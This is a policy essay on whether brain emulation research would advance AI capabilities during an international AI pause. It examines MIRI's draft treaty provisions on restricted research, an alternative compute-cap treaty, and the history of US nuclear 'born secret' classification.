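Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, claimed in 2026 that a partly completed emulation would mostly advance AI. He would welcome a finished human emulation, because he thinks the emulated person could improve their own intelligence and then prevent an AI disaster, but he objects to the partial emulations that would come first. He uses "partial emulation" to mean anything on a computer that reproduces some feature that makes human brains powerful, or the knowledge of how to build such a thing. A partial emulation need not talk or behave like an animal, so an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over several days would count.

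Benson-Tilsen argues that scientists will understand some parts of the brain years before others, because the parts differ enormously in how hard they are to study. Electrical signals last milliseconds, while changes in gene activity can alter a neuron's behaviour over hours. Some cell types are rare and some regions are hard to reach. No instrument covers all of this. Calcium imaging can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), but it is too slow to catch individual spikes in many kinds of cell. Electrodes can catch spikes, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Benson-Tilsen grants that one can imagine a project that spends 95% of its effort on building a scanner and then receives all its data at once, but nothing in the history of the field looks like that. Wiring maps have grown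 over four decades from a worm to a fly to a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

An AI developer can start work with an incomplete understanding of the brain. If engineers know how the cortex learns but not how it stores a memory for years, they can attach an ordinary database. A team emulating a particular person can't make that substitution, because the result would not be that person. Byrnes made much the same point in 2023, when he asked why emulation might take years longer than brain-like AI even if we already had a complete human connectome. Unlike an AI developer, the emulation team would have to translate one individual's memories into a form that suits computer chips, might need information that the connectome lacks, and would have to run a mind adapted to a body it no longer has.

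Benson-Tilsen expects emulation researchers to make the problem worse by filling gaps with machine learning. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to model the fruit fly's motion-vision circuits. They built a network with the circuits' wiring, then trained the unknown properties of its neurons until the network could detect motion in video. The trained neurons behaved much like real ones. But the fly's visual wiring is largely innate and researchers know it cell by cell, so the network had few other ways to solve the task. Benson-Tilsen thinks that each round of training would make a less constrained model of human cortex more capable but dilute whatever the researchers had copied from the person, because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to be human.

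The benefit would come only at the end, because a copy probably would not keep its human motives unless it reproduced many features of the brain correctly. Benson-Tilsen guesses that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad.

Whether an emulation project is worth starting depends on its chance of finishing and on how much good an emulation would do compared with the harm from a leaked partial result. Suppose that finishing would do ten times as much good as a leak would do harm, and that every project that fails to finish ends in a leak. If p is the chance of finishing, the project is worth starting only if 10p is greater than 1 − p, so p must exceed one in eleven. If finishing would do only twice as much good, p must exceed one in three. A pause would raise p, because researchers would have decades in which no AI company overtook them. But it would also raise the threshold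 that p must exceed, because a leaked algorithm would do more harm to the compute cap.

Benson-Tilsen concedes that he is not a neuroscientist and that he formed most of these opinions recently. He thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce partial emulations soon, so he objects to projects that aim at emulation. He also concedes that partial emulations may be harder for AI developers to use than he believes. He adds that if Flourish or Astera had already found the brain's dangerous algorithms, an emulation project would add little risk, and racing to finish one could make sense.

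He also accepts that few ideas from neuroscience have been used in AI so far, which he attributes to neuroscience not having got very far. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the historical record is not evidence for or against his view. His main evidence that AI developers would take the results is an analogy with AI safety research. He believes that this research failed to make AI safe and sped up AI development, because nobody could learn how to build a safe AI without learning something new about building AI. Many safety researchers would dispute that history. The claim about developers still looks sound without it, since companies with hundreds of millions of dollars are openly looking for the brain's algorithms.

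### Learning machinery and drives

Byrnes agrees that an organisation aiming at a true human emulation would create dangerous capabilities along the way, but he disagrees about mapping because of a theory of how functions are divided within the brain.

Temporal-difference learning illustrates the division. It specifies how an error should change a program's predictions of reward, but not what counts as reward. A programmer supplies that, for instance as the score in a game. In an animal, something in the brain has to make sweetness, warmth or company rewarding. Byrnes thinks this is mostly the role of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that also regulates hunger and body temperature. In his theory, the cortex and a few other large structures run general learning algorithms that can pick up almost anything. An AI developer wants to know about these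 algorithms and has little use for the drives, which someone would need to understand to give an AI a human-like concern for others.

Byrnes would therefore like scientists to work out the drives first and the cortex much later. He fears that in the opposite order people would have a powerful learning algorithm and no idea how to make it compassionate. Neuroscience is following the opposite order, because nearly all the researchers who are good at algorithms study the cortex and its close partners. The cortex is probably also easier to understand, since it repeats a similar circuit across its surface, whereas Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. He estimates that scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, a rate at which the job would take several centuries. He wants connectomes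 because they would show which groups are worth studying.

Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, make a similar case to American policymakers. They complain that the existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Byrnes says he had some part in the essay's creation, so it is not quite independent support.

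Byrnes argues that a connectome would not help AI developers much because it is a snapshot. A map of the cortex records the equivalent of a model's trained weights and gives only indirect information about the process that set them. Similarly, someone who downloads a language model's weights cannot tell from them how the company trained it. Scientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and Byrnes doubts that a whole-brain map would add much to what small grants have already funded. The modest returns from MICrONS support his argument.

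His argument holds for one map of one brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count ten complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans* across five stages of its development, and researchers have used such a series to see how the wiring changes with age. Cheaper mapping would let them compare trained and untrained mice in the same way. Methods that label proteins as well as trace cells might also show which synapses had recently strengthened. So the same technology could be nearly harmless or quite revealing, depending on how many brains a laboratory maps and what the animals did beforehand.

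In their debate, Benson-Tilsen said he half believed in the exception for mapping but did not accept it. He pointed out that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and that human cortex may differ from mouse cortex in ways that would give engineers new ideas. He also distrusts attempts to pick out safe projects, because researchers have often promised a little acceleration of AI in return for a lot of safety, with bad results, and funders could not tell the good promises from the bad. He compared funding such work to shopping at a used-car lot where there is probably a good deal somewhere but the buyer can't identify it.

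Byrnes thought this was an overreaction and wanted the argument judged on its merits. He said that such a strict standard would have ruled out publishing Benson-Tilsen's own best-known work, a mathematical theory of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to unproven statements. Benson-Tilsen agreed that he probably should not have published it.

Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes still disagree about strategy. Benson-Tilsen wants to delay advanced AI for as long as possible and thinks it is more likely than not to be over twenty years away. Byrnes expects it sooner, regards a very long delay as unrealistic, and would accept AI arriving slightly earlier for a better chance of making it safe. A government that had imposed a pause would already have chosen delay, which favours Benson-Tilsen's standard. But the research Byrnes wants is slow, with a bare-bones human connectome arriving in about 2040 if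 all goes well, and a long pause would give it time to produce results before advanced AI arrives.

### Could a project copy a brain without understanding it?

If the danger comes from understanding how the brain works, a project might scan a brain and simulate it without trying to understand it. Benson-Tilsen describes an extreme version, in which a hypothetical scanner records every atom and a computer simulates them all. If the simulation failed, the project would disband and publish nothing. He calls the idea coherent but does not believe anyone could carry it out.

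One obstacle to emulation is the computation it requires. Byrnes points out that the fastest computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating the transistors in its chips, although any phone can run a program that reproduces the game's logic. A brain is far more complicated than *Pong*, so an emulator has to leave out almost all of the brain's physical detail.

Researchers who leave details out of an emulation have to know which ones matter. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes the neuroscientist's shortcut, which is to classify all the types of neuron, model each type once, and reuse the model for every neuron of that type. Engineers similarly assume that all resistors of one kind behave alike. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend another shortcut, which is to learn in small animals how a cell's structure predicts its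 behaviour, and then apply the relationship to mammals, whose neurons are too numerous to record. There is some evidence for this, as researchers found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex is a good guide to its strength. But both shortcuts produce general models of how neurons work, which AI developers could use in ways that they could not use a file of atomic positions.

Nobody knows yet how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question, and list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), particular proteins and the chemicals that modulate whole circuits among the details that might matter. Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and it has only 302 neurons, yet the best models reproduce only a few specific behaviours.

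The fruit fly is more encouraging, because copying its brain went surprisingly far without any theory of how that brain works. One group took the fly's complete wiring diagram and gave every neuron the same simple behaviour, in which it adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The model had no body, as *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* notes, but it predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. However, a fly does not have to learn to groom itself, and the behaviour is largely present in the wiring from the start. The model contained no learning rule, so its success is little evidence about whether anyone could copy a brain that learns.

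Even a perfect copy of a brain made without understanding how it works would soon reveal usable algorithms. Its owner could stop it, change one synapse, rerun the same minute and read the state of every dendrite, which no experimenter can do with a living mouse. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) lists reverse-engineering evolution's solutions to hard computational problems among the reasons for building such models. A developer could also exploit a copied circuit by enlarging and retraining it, even if some defenders of emulation are right that full access does not guarantee an explanation, since engineers can inspect every number inside a language model and still cannot explain how it works.

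No one has a practical way to copy a brain without understanding how it works. If someone did, the emulation would come before the learning algorithm, which is the order a pause requires.

### Does an emulation have to learn?

Another way to avoid finding the learning rule is to build an emulation without one. Experts disagree on whether the result would count as an emulation. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, for *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, that emulating means replicating the architecture that produced the behaviour. The report accordingly counts a model as an emulation if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Depending on the level chosen, a model that cannot learn could qualify. The report's scale for plasticity runs from a completely static network, through brief changes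 and rules based on the timing of spikes, to the growth and pruning of connections. A separate scale grades how long a model can keep learning, from seconds to years.

Benson-Tilsen reads the report's minimum standard for an emulation as not requiring plasticity. The report's short summary does include "how connections change over time" in its definition of an emulation. But the full report offers "only a glimpse" of plasticity, and the summary lists tools for studying it as exploratory technology, among projects costing $10 million or more. The McGovern Institute quotes a researcher as saying there is no scientific consensus on what makes an emulation good enough. On present plans, then, emulation researchers would first produce models that cannot learn, and models that can learn would come much later.

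A frozen emulation would be of limited use. Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost most of his hippocampus to surgery in 1953, could hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. A frozen emulation would lack even Molaison's remaining ability to learn new skills. If it stayed accurate for 30 seconds, it could read about 125 words at an ordinary pace before someone had to reset it. Some enthusiasts propose running many copies in sequence, each leaving notes for the next. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this would achieve more than a modern language model can, and nobody has tested it.

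Researchers could instead give the frozen brain an engineered learning rule, such as backpropagation, which would reveal nothing about the cortex. But the emulation would behave like the person for half a minute, then become gradually stranger as it learned in a way no human does, which would undermine the reason for trusting it.

Medical researchers might be content with a frozen model, for example to simulate how a seizure spreads. Researchers who want to use emulations to make AI safe need a mind that can work on a hard problem for months, which requires the learning rule. AI safety is therefore both the best reason for a government to exempt emulation from a pause and the purpose that leads to the most dangerous finding.

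### Four outputs of an emulation laboratory

To judge what an AI developer could use from emulation research, it helps to distinguish between a laboratory's wiring diagrams, its fitted models of brain regions, its written and tested learning rules, and the tools that produced them.

A wiring diagram, or connectome, usually shows the position and size of each synapse. A developer could look for repeated patterns of connection and build them into an artificial network, as Fukushima did with the cells that Hubel and Wiesel described, or use the sizes of the synapses to set the network's starting weights. Either would take much guesswork, because most current maps lack the molecular detail that shows how a synapse behaves. The gain for AI is likely to be small and slow unless a laboratory releases a series of maps that shows learning in progress.

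A fitted model is a program whose simulated neurons respond as the recorded ones did. A developer can use it more easily than a map, because he can run it at once and retrain it with standard machine-learning methods in modern simulation software. Benson-Tilsen worries that somebody will take a model of mouse cortex, enlarge it about a thousandfold and train it. The computation would be feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with simplified neurons takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year of simulated life would need about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the 10²² at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring. A version with as many neurons as a human brain, about 1,200 times more, would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ after about three months of simulated life.

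These figures do not include the cost of learning, and the simplified neurons may lack whatever gives the cortex its abilities. Recordings of ordinary brain activity also often cannot determine a model's parameters uniquely, so two models could match the same data and behave quite differently under other conditions. A model of mouse visual cortex with fixed parameters mainly reproduces mouse vision, which AI companies do not need. The danger rises sharply if the model can learn, because the file then contains a working learning rule even if the laboratory never wrote one down.

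The laboratory would test a written learning rule by checking whether a model using it learns as the animal does. The rule would be the most valuable of the four to a developer, because a developer could program it into an existing network in days. The developer would still have to test whether it beat backpropagation, which earlier brain-like rules have not done on large tasks. But each trial would take little compute, so the developer could run many of them below any plausible compute cap.

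The tools include microscopes, chemical labels, software that traces neurons through images and software that fits models to recordings. They contain no brain algorithm, but they let other people look for one. As Benson-Tilsen says, a team that can copy a whole brain can certainly copy a small piece of cortex. News that a method works also encourages others to try it. The tools can save a lot of time. Checking the local branches of one mouse pyramidal neuron by hand takes about 40 hours, so a thousand neurons would take one person about 20 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a program, PATHFINDER, whose developers report an 84-fold improvement on high-quality images. If that held for these neurons, the same job would take about three months.

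Besides tracing, however, a developer who wanted the learning rule would need live animals, microscopes that can follow synapses for weeks, and people who know how to use them. Flourish, which is building that kind of laboratory, expects to need years. That delay would matter much less under a pause lasting decades than it does to a company racing its rivals.

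## What do existing pause proposals say about brain research?

Existing pause proposals contain almost nothing about brain research. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to addressing it, but mentions it only once, in a note. The draft's rules would not affect most neuroscience, but they could apply to a laboratory that discovered how the cortex learns. The draft does not settle how soon that laboratory would have to report the discovery, or whether it could publish in the meantime. A treaty proposed in 2023 would instead let scientists publish, and would lower the compute cap as algorithms improve.

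### Articles VIII and IX

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify, which it calls Restricted Research. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Restricted Research includes training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computation it needs. It also includes ways of training AI outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs.

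An international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the agreement. Its Research Controls division, where each signatory would have a representative, would sort Restricted Research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and let the division review it, and they would have to prevent Banned Research. The draft does not give examples of either class. The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could change them.

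The article would also forbid governments to help anyone else do Banned Research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop people from evading the ban by dividing a project between countries, for example when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. But under this wording, a state university that taught students a banned learning rule would put its government in breach, just as a laboratory that developed the rule would.

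Article IX covers enforcement. Each government would assign an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and run a secure channel for reporting "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted material. The agency would pass these reports to the Research Controls division. The United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted ones.

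Neuroscience comes up in the notes to Article VIII. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement "keeps the door open to potentially restrict research in other AI paradigms" if that research "seems likely to lead to ASI". Their examples are connectomics, brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms (programs that evolve solutions by variation and selection) and "good old-fashioned AI", which follows hand-written rules. The article itself goes slightly further, because its first paragraph already covers other kinds of AI if the work would materially advance towards superintelligence.

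They keep this option for two reasons. First, other kinds of AI would probably need far less computation than today's, so a compute cap would not limit them. Second, they observe that people learn from much less data than current AI does, and conclude that much more efficient algorithms must exist. Neuroscientists who study learning in the cortex are looking for such algorithms.

Connectomics is an odd example, because a single wiring map would help an AI developer much less than a tested learning rule would, and the note does not mention such rules.

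### What changed after the book

The November 2025 draft was MIRI's second. MIRI published the first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, online that September alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Article VIII of the first draft was much broader.

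| | Book version | November 2025 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better training methods | Any improvement to the capabilities or efficiency of frontier AI | Only a significant gain in capability or a dramatic cut in computation |
| Other kinds of AI | All research into "paradigms beyond machine learning" | Only work that would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| Narrow applications | No exemption in the article | Permitted and encouraged |
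| Lasting changes to the boundaries | A majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China must both agree |
| Monitoring of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

Under the book version, a company building brain-inspired AI that did not use machine learning would have been doing Restricted Research from its first day, however little it had achieved. Experiments on a mouse's cortex would still have been legal, because the article applied only to AI research. The November draft restricts research based on what it would lead to. This spares most brain-inspired work but requires somebody to predict the result.

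The new exemption covers research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and "scientific discovery". It would probably allow a model of how seizures spread, a device that lets paralysed people move a cursor, and software that traces neurons through microscope images. Most experiments that record brain activity would not need the exemption, because they do not concern AI training.

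A laboratory that discovered a learning rule would get little protection, because the exemption's second condition is that the research must not advance general cognitive capabilities towards superintelligence. The laboratory would be exempt if the rule turned out to be useless for AI, but it would lose the exemption if the rule beat backpropagation by a wide margin, whatever its scientists had intended.

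The voting rules also changed. In the book version, the council would have consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. If they could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present would have decided. With the minimum attendance of ten, six votes could have extended the ban to connectomics. In the November draft, either the United States or China could block such an extension. This makes a badly judged restriction on neuroscience less likely, but it also lets either government protect a promising brain programme of its own by refusing to agree.

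The newer draft omits Article VIII from the list of articles whose technical definitions the head of the Technical Body can propose to change. The book version included it. The head can still change the boundaries of restricted research in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China approve it. The omission is probably accidental, because Article VIII is worded as if ordinary changes are also possible. If it is deliberate, extending the ban to brain research would require either an emergency order or a formal amendment to the agreement, which the United States and China would both have to approve.

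MIRI's 2026 work does not fill these gaps. Its *Summary* of the agreement repeats the exemption for narrow applications and does not mention neuroscience. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban but takes no position on which research they should prohibit. No pause proposal from 2026 appears to contain a rule for brain research.

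### A laboratory finds the learning rule

A laboratory building an emulation of mouse cortex might discover from its recordings how the animal's synapses correct errors. Before that discovery, it would probably have broken no rule. The national agency may have listed cortical learning as a field close to Restricted Research, in which case officials would already know the laboratory and might have interviewed its staff.

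The discovery counts as restricted only if it would greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train. The scientists can't tell this from the recordings. They would have to program the rule into an artificial network and compare it with backpropagation, but that comparison could itself count as restricted research into training methods and break the agreement. They could ask the Research Controls division instead, but they would have to describe the rule to get a useful answer.

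At first, the scientists themselves would decide, because nobody else would know about the learning rule. Once they reported it, the division would class it as Controlled or Banned. If the existing categories did not cover it, the head of the Technical Body could immediately expand them to cover it for thirty days while the United States and China considered whether to make the change permanent.

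The draft sets no deadline for reporting discoveries, though it requires two weeks' notice before anyone moves AI chips and gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another government's complaint. It also requires governments to set up the reporting channel but does not require scientists to use it. National law would have to add that duty, and in the United States the constitution might limit what such a law could require.

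The draft would prohibit the laboratory from publishing only if the work were classed as Banned Research. It requires monitoring of Controlled Research but does not forbid its publication. It has no explicit rule for the period before the division decides, but the reporting channel is also meant for "containment", which suggests that the scientists should wait. If they posted the paper online first, a later ban could not undo the disclosure.

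A ban would also stop the emulation project from using its own discovery, since governments would have to prevent the research as well as its publication. A government that wanted an emulation able to learn would therefore prefer the Controlled class, but then the laboratory might publish the discovery. The draft has no class that, like national classification, lets approved scientists continue in secret, so negotiators would need to add one.

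Reporting the learning rule would also spread it, because Article X requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives that bears on compliance, unfiltered. A discovery reported by a laboratory in Zurich could soon reach American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which have more chips and engineers to exploit it. The draft does have rules to protect confidential information, and it does not specify how much technical detail a report must contain. Sharing with both countries makes sense if each mainly wants to be sure that the other isn't cheating, but it is a poor way to keep an algorithm from the governments most able to use it.

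The emulation could break the rules even if the division never looked at the learning rule. The draft counts any computer system that can learn from experience as AI, and any process that optimises such a system's parameters as training, even without backpropagation. An emulation that learned would arguably be in training for as long as it ran. The effect would depend heavily on the brain's size. At roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, a simplified mouse brain would take about three years to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations. A simplified brain with as many neurons as a human's would pass the threshold in about a day. It would also need more than a hundred H100 chips to run at normal speed, so it would have to run in a monitored facility.

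Above that threshold, a project may use only training methods on an approved list and must show its code to inspectors before it starts. A newly discovered cortical learning rule would not be on the list. The head of the Technical Body could grant an exception for an activity he considered safe, unless the United States or China vetoed it. So a human-scale emulation that learned would need both governments to allow it, whether or not the paper describing its learning rule was published.

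Even after a leak, the approved list would stop law-abiding developers from using the rule in training runs above the threshold, but it would not restrict smaller runs.

### Lowering the cap instead of restricting research

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes forbidding AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulating those above 10²¹. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, because dangerous AI will need less computation as algorithms improve. The treaty defines algorithmic improvement, but none of its articles restricts research into it or the publication of that research.

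Under Miotti's treaty, the laboratory could publish its learning rule, and governments could lower the cap at their next meeting. They would still stop the project later, because Miotti counts a system "designed to think or act like a human" as AI and his treaty bans human-level AI however little computation it uses. That ban would almost certainly cover a finished human emulation. The November draft, by contrast, could suppress the rule but includes a way to permit the emulation.

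Unlike secrecy, lowering the cap does not require anyone to judge which manuscripts are dangerous, and it works whether the learning rule came from a mouse laboratory or a computer search. Publication helps regulators, who can measure how much the new rule improves training and cut the cap by the same factor. If one country kept the rule secret, the others would not know that their cap was too high.

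But governments can't keep lowering the cap for long if research continues. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a cap that starts at C has to fall to C/gᵗ after t years to have the same effect. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²¹ in a little over six years. A single H100 can perform 10²¹ operations in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, which would eventually become dangerous too, and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main argument for restricting research as well as computation.

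Lowering the cap looks better as a response to one discovery during a pause that has already stopped most AI research. A single tenfold cut would not affect ordinary computers, but it would make enforcement harder, because the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 of equipment) to one or two (about $50,000). Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than a hundred chips to be quite difficult to find.

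The November draft keeps the option of lowering the cap alongside its research ban. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could lower the cap immediately for thirty days, without waiting for an annual meeting. This power would be more useful than the ban if the learning rule were already public.

### Objections to a research ban

Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows what the ban covers. To apply the terms "materially advance" and "significantly increase", officials would have to predict the effects of research, and the history of neuroscience gives little reason to trust such predictions. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, but they argue that a narrow one would be worse, because banning only machine learning would encourage people to pursue superintelligence by other methods. This is a good answer for engineers, who usually know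 what they are trying to build, but a weaker one for neuroscientists, who may have no interest in AI and no idea that a finding would matter to it. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which introduces the book version, describes the text as a starting point written by people who are not policy experts and may have made mistakes.

A single division would interpret and apply the categories and propose changes to them. A laboratory could ask it for clarification but could not appeal, since only governments can use the dispute resolution procedure. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China could veto the division's decisions, and that narrow powers and transparency would reduce abuse. They add that an unrestricted race would be more dangerous to liberty, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Even if they are right about the race,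 the veto protects those two governments and does little for a scientist whose government supports the ban. Negotiators could fix much of this by adding a right of appeal and a deadline for decisions.

The hardest objection to answer is that small groups could ignore the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, based on the number of people credited in six companies' technical reports and an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. Perhaps a few hundred of these staff are critical. These numbers are small enough to make it feasible to track the people who build today's AI. But Scher and colleagues concede that work on other kinds of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

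In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk given a few months before the November draft, Scher (2025) called the verification of a research ban one of the plan's weak points. He described his list of methods as "a kitchen sink approach" and was not sure that it would work. His 2026 paper expands the list to 28 possible mechanisms, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Both versions of MIRI's treaty rely heavily on whistleblowers and promise asylum to those who need it.

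A ban can work without catching everyone. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law and want to stay employed, so they suggest that governments start with funding and publication. This seems right for neuroscience, where few people can afford to work alone. A funder or a university would notice the years of animal experiments behind a new learning rule. But analysing published recordings needs only a computer, so an agency that watched only laboratories would miss it.

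Inspectors could not make up for this, because the draft allows surprise inspections of suspected sites only if the United States and China both consent. Either government could therefore refuse an inspection of its own laboratories.

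## What does the born-secret rule do, and did it work?

Under the born-secret rule, information about nuclear weapons and the materials for them is a US government secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The rule grew out of wartime secrecy and is still law. Nuclear secrecy probably delayed some countries by a few years, but the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium seems to have delayed them more. A learning algorithm would lack most of that physical barrier, because computers are already common and a better algorithm would let people do more with the ones they have.

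### The physicists' silence

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been looking for a nuclear chain reaction for several years. If each split atom released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible. Szilard did not want to help Germany build one, so in early 1939 he asked physicists in the United States and France to stop publishing on the subject.

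Few of the physicists liked the idea of secrecy. Szilard had met the same resistance in Britain, where scientists found it "entirely alien", according to Physics Today (1976). Enrico Fermi, who was running fission experiments in New York, wanted to publish but accepted the majority's view. Then a French group published its neutron measurements in *Nature* in March, and Fermi saw no reason to stay silent. About a month later, a German scientist and his assistant wrote to their War Office about the new physics. Badash (1986) describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939.

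The physicists tried again in 1940, after the war had begun, with more success. Szilard held back one of his papers in February. In April an admiral observing a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit, because the government would do nothing. Journals then began sending fission papers to a panel of physicists, who could delay them until after the war.

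According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002), the most important paper that the physicists withheld was probably the one reporting how few neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi's group found that pure graphite, a form of carbon, would work, and the Americans designed their reactors around it. German physicists made a similar measurement, got the wrong answer, and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which examines how the United States could classify AI research, cites this case as a precedent.

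Historians disagree about how much the missing paper mattered. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, points out that another German physicist had explained by 1941 how impurities spoil graphite. In Walker's account, the army knew that purified graphite might work and chose heavy water largely because of cost. Germany also never gave its project the industrial resources that a bomb required, so its scientists might have failed even with the American figure.

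The silence also alerted the Soviet Union. Early in 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, searched American and British journals and found nothing on fission. Fermi, Szilard and other well-known names had disappeared from print. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb (House Committee on Government Operations, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, 1980). Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb in 1941, so Flyorov's letter was at most one reason the Soviet project started later in 1942.

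### Secret from the moment of creation

The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, treated everything it produced as secret. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, officials gave little thought to the principles for releasing any of it until near the end of the war. The project's lawyers had filed 25 patent applications in sealed packages, and when officials broke the seals in 1979, they kept all 25 secret.

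After the war many scientists wanted to go back to publishing freely. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law, in December 1945, would have let basic scientific results circulate and restricted only the techniques for achieving them. Early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee dropped the distinction and created a new category of secret, Restricted Data.

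The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data as "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), or using that material to generate power. Data on these subjects was secret, without any official having to review it, until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could be safely published.

Under ordinary classification, by contrast, information is normally "born in the open", as Zhang and Henderson put it in *AI "Born Secret"?*, and becomes secret only when an official acts. President Obama's 2009 executive order, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, requires an authorised official to decide that disclosure could damage national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced. Officials may not classify basic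 research that has no clear connection to national security. They therefore could not ordinarily classify a private company's learning algorithm.

Restricted Data can include private work because the law covers "all data", whoever produced it. The Attorney General read the law this way in 1947 but admitted that Congress could remove doubt by adding "whatever the source or origin". Congress did not do so. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that the disclosure will do so, commits a crime, and the government can ask a court to block the disclosure in advance. Whether blocking disclosure in this way is constitutional remains unsettled, because the main test, a 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine, ended before an appeal court ruled.

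Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 because companies wanted to build reactors. It left the definition of Restricted Data essentially unchanged but let companies see some of this data if they accepted the Commission's security rules. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 Act as a model for AI because the Act opened the industry to private firms under a single federal regulator.

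The Act also told the Commission to keep reviewing what it could release. A committee had already set out principles in November 1945 for weighing the public benefit of release against the risk, and Physics Today still described them as the foundation of policy in 1950. In August 1948 the Commission opened all of mathematics and instrumentation, along with any physics or biology that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. New work in an opened field was unclassified from the start, so the reach of the born-secret rule depended on the Commission's list of open subjects.

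### Researchers and companies under the rule

Scientists outside the Commission often could not tell what information was secret. In 1946 physicists at the University of Pennsylvania turned seminar notes into a textbook on fission. They claimed in the introduction that any physicist could have worked out the contents from the recent literature and the Smyth Report, the government's account of the bomb project. They ran into legal trouble when they sent the book to McGraw-Hill, as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes, and another publisher released it two years later.

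The complaints continued after the 1954 revision. In 1957 the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon told Congress that nobody outside the Commission's declassification division knew for certain what it had released, and that outsiders "dare not publish an original thought". An engineering professor, V. Lawrence Parsegian, testified that because of secrecy only a favoured few could learn about the problems of reactors and so have new ideas for solving them. In 1956 the Commission had told Congress that its rules did not interfere with its duty to encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy. Kenyon and Parsegian had professional reasons to want more openness, and neither measured how much research the rule prevented.

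During the 1950s the Commission avoided the question of private research by keeping nearly all secret work under contract. Then, in 1960, several American companies asked to develop the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Commission worried that centrifuges would let small, easily hidden plants produce bomb material cheaply. But it could hardly refuse, because European companies had done much of the recent work and American firms would otherwise fall behind.

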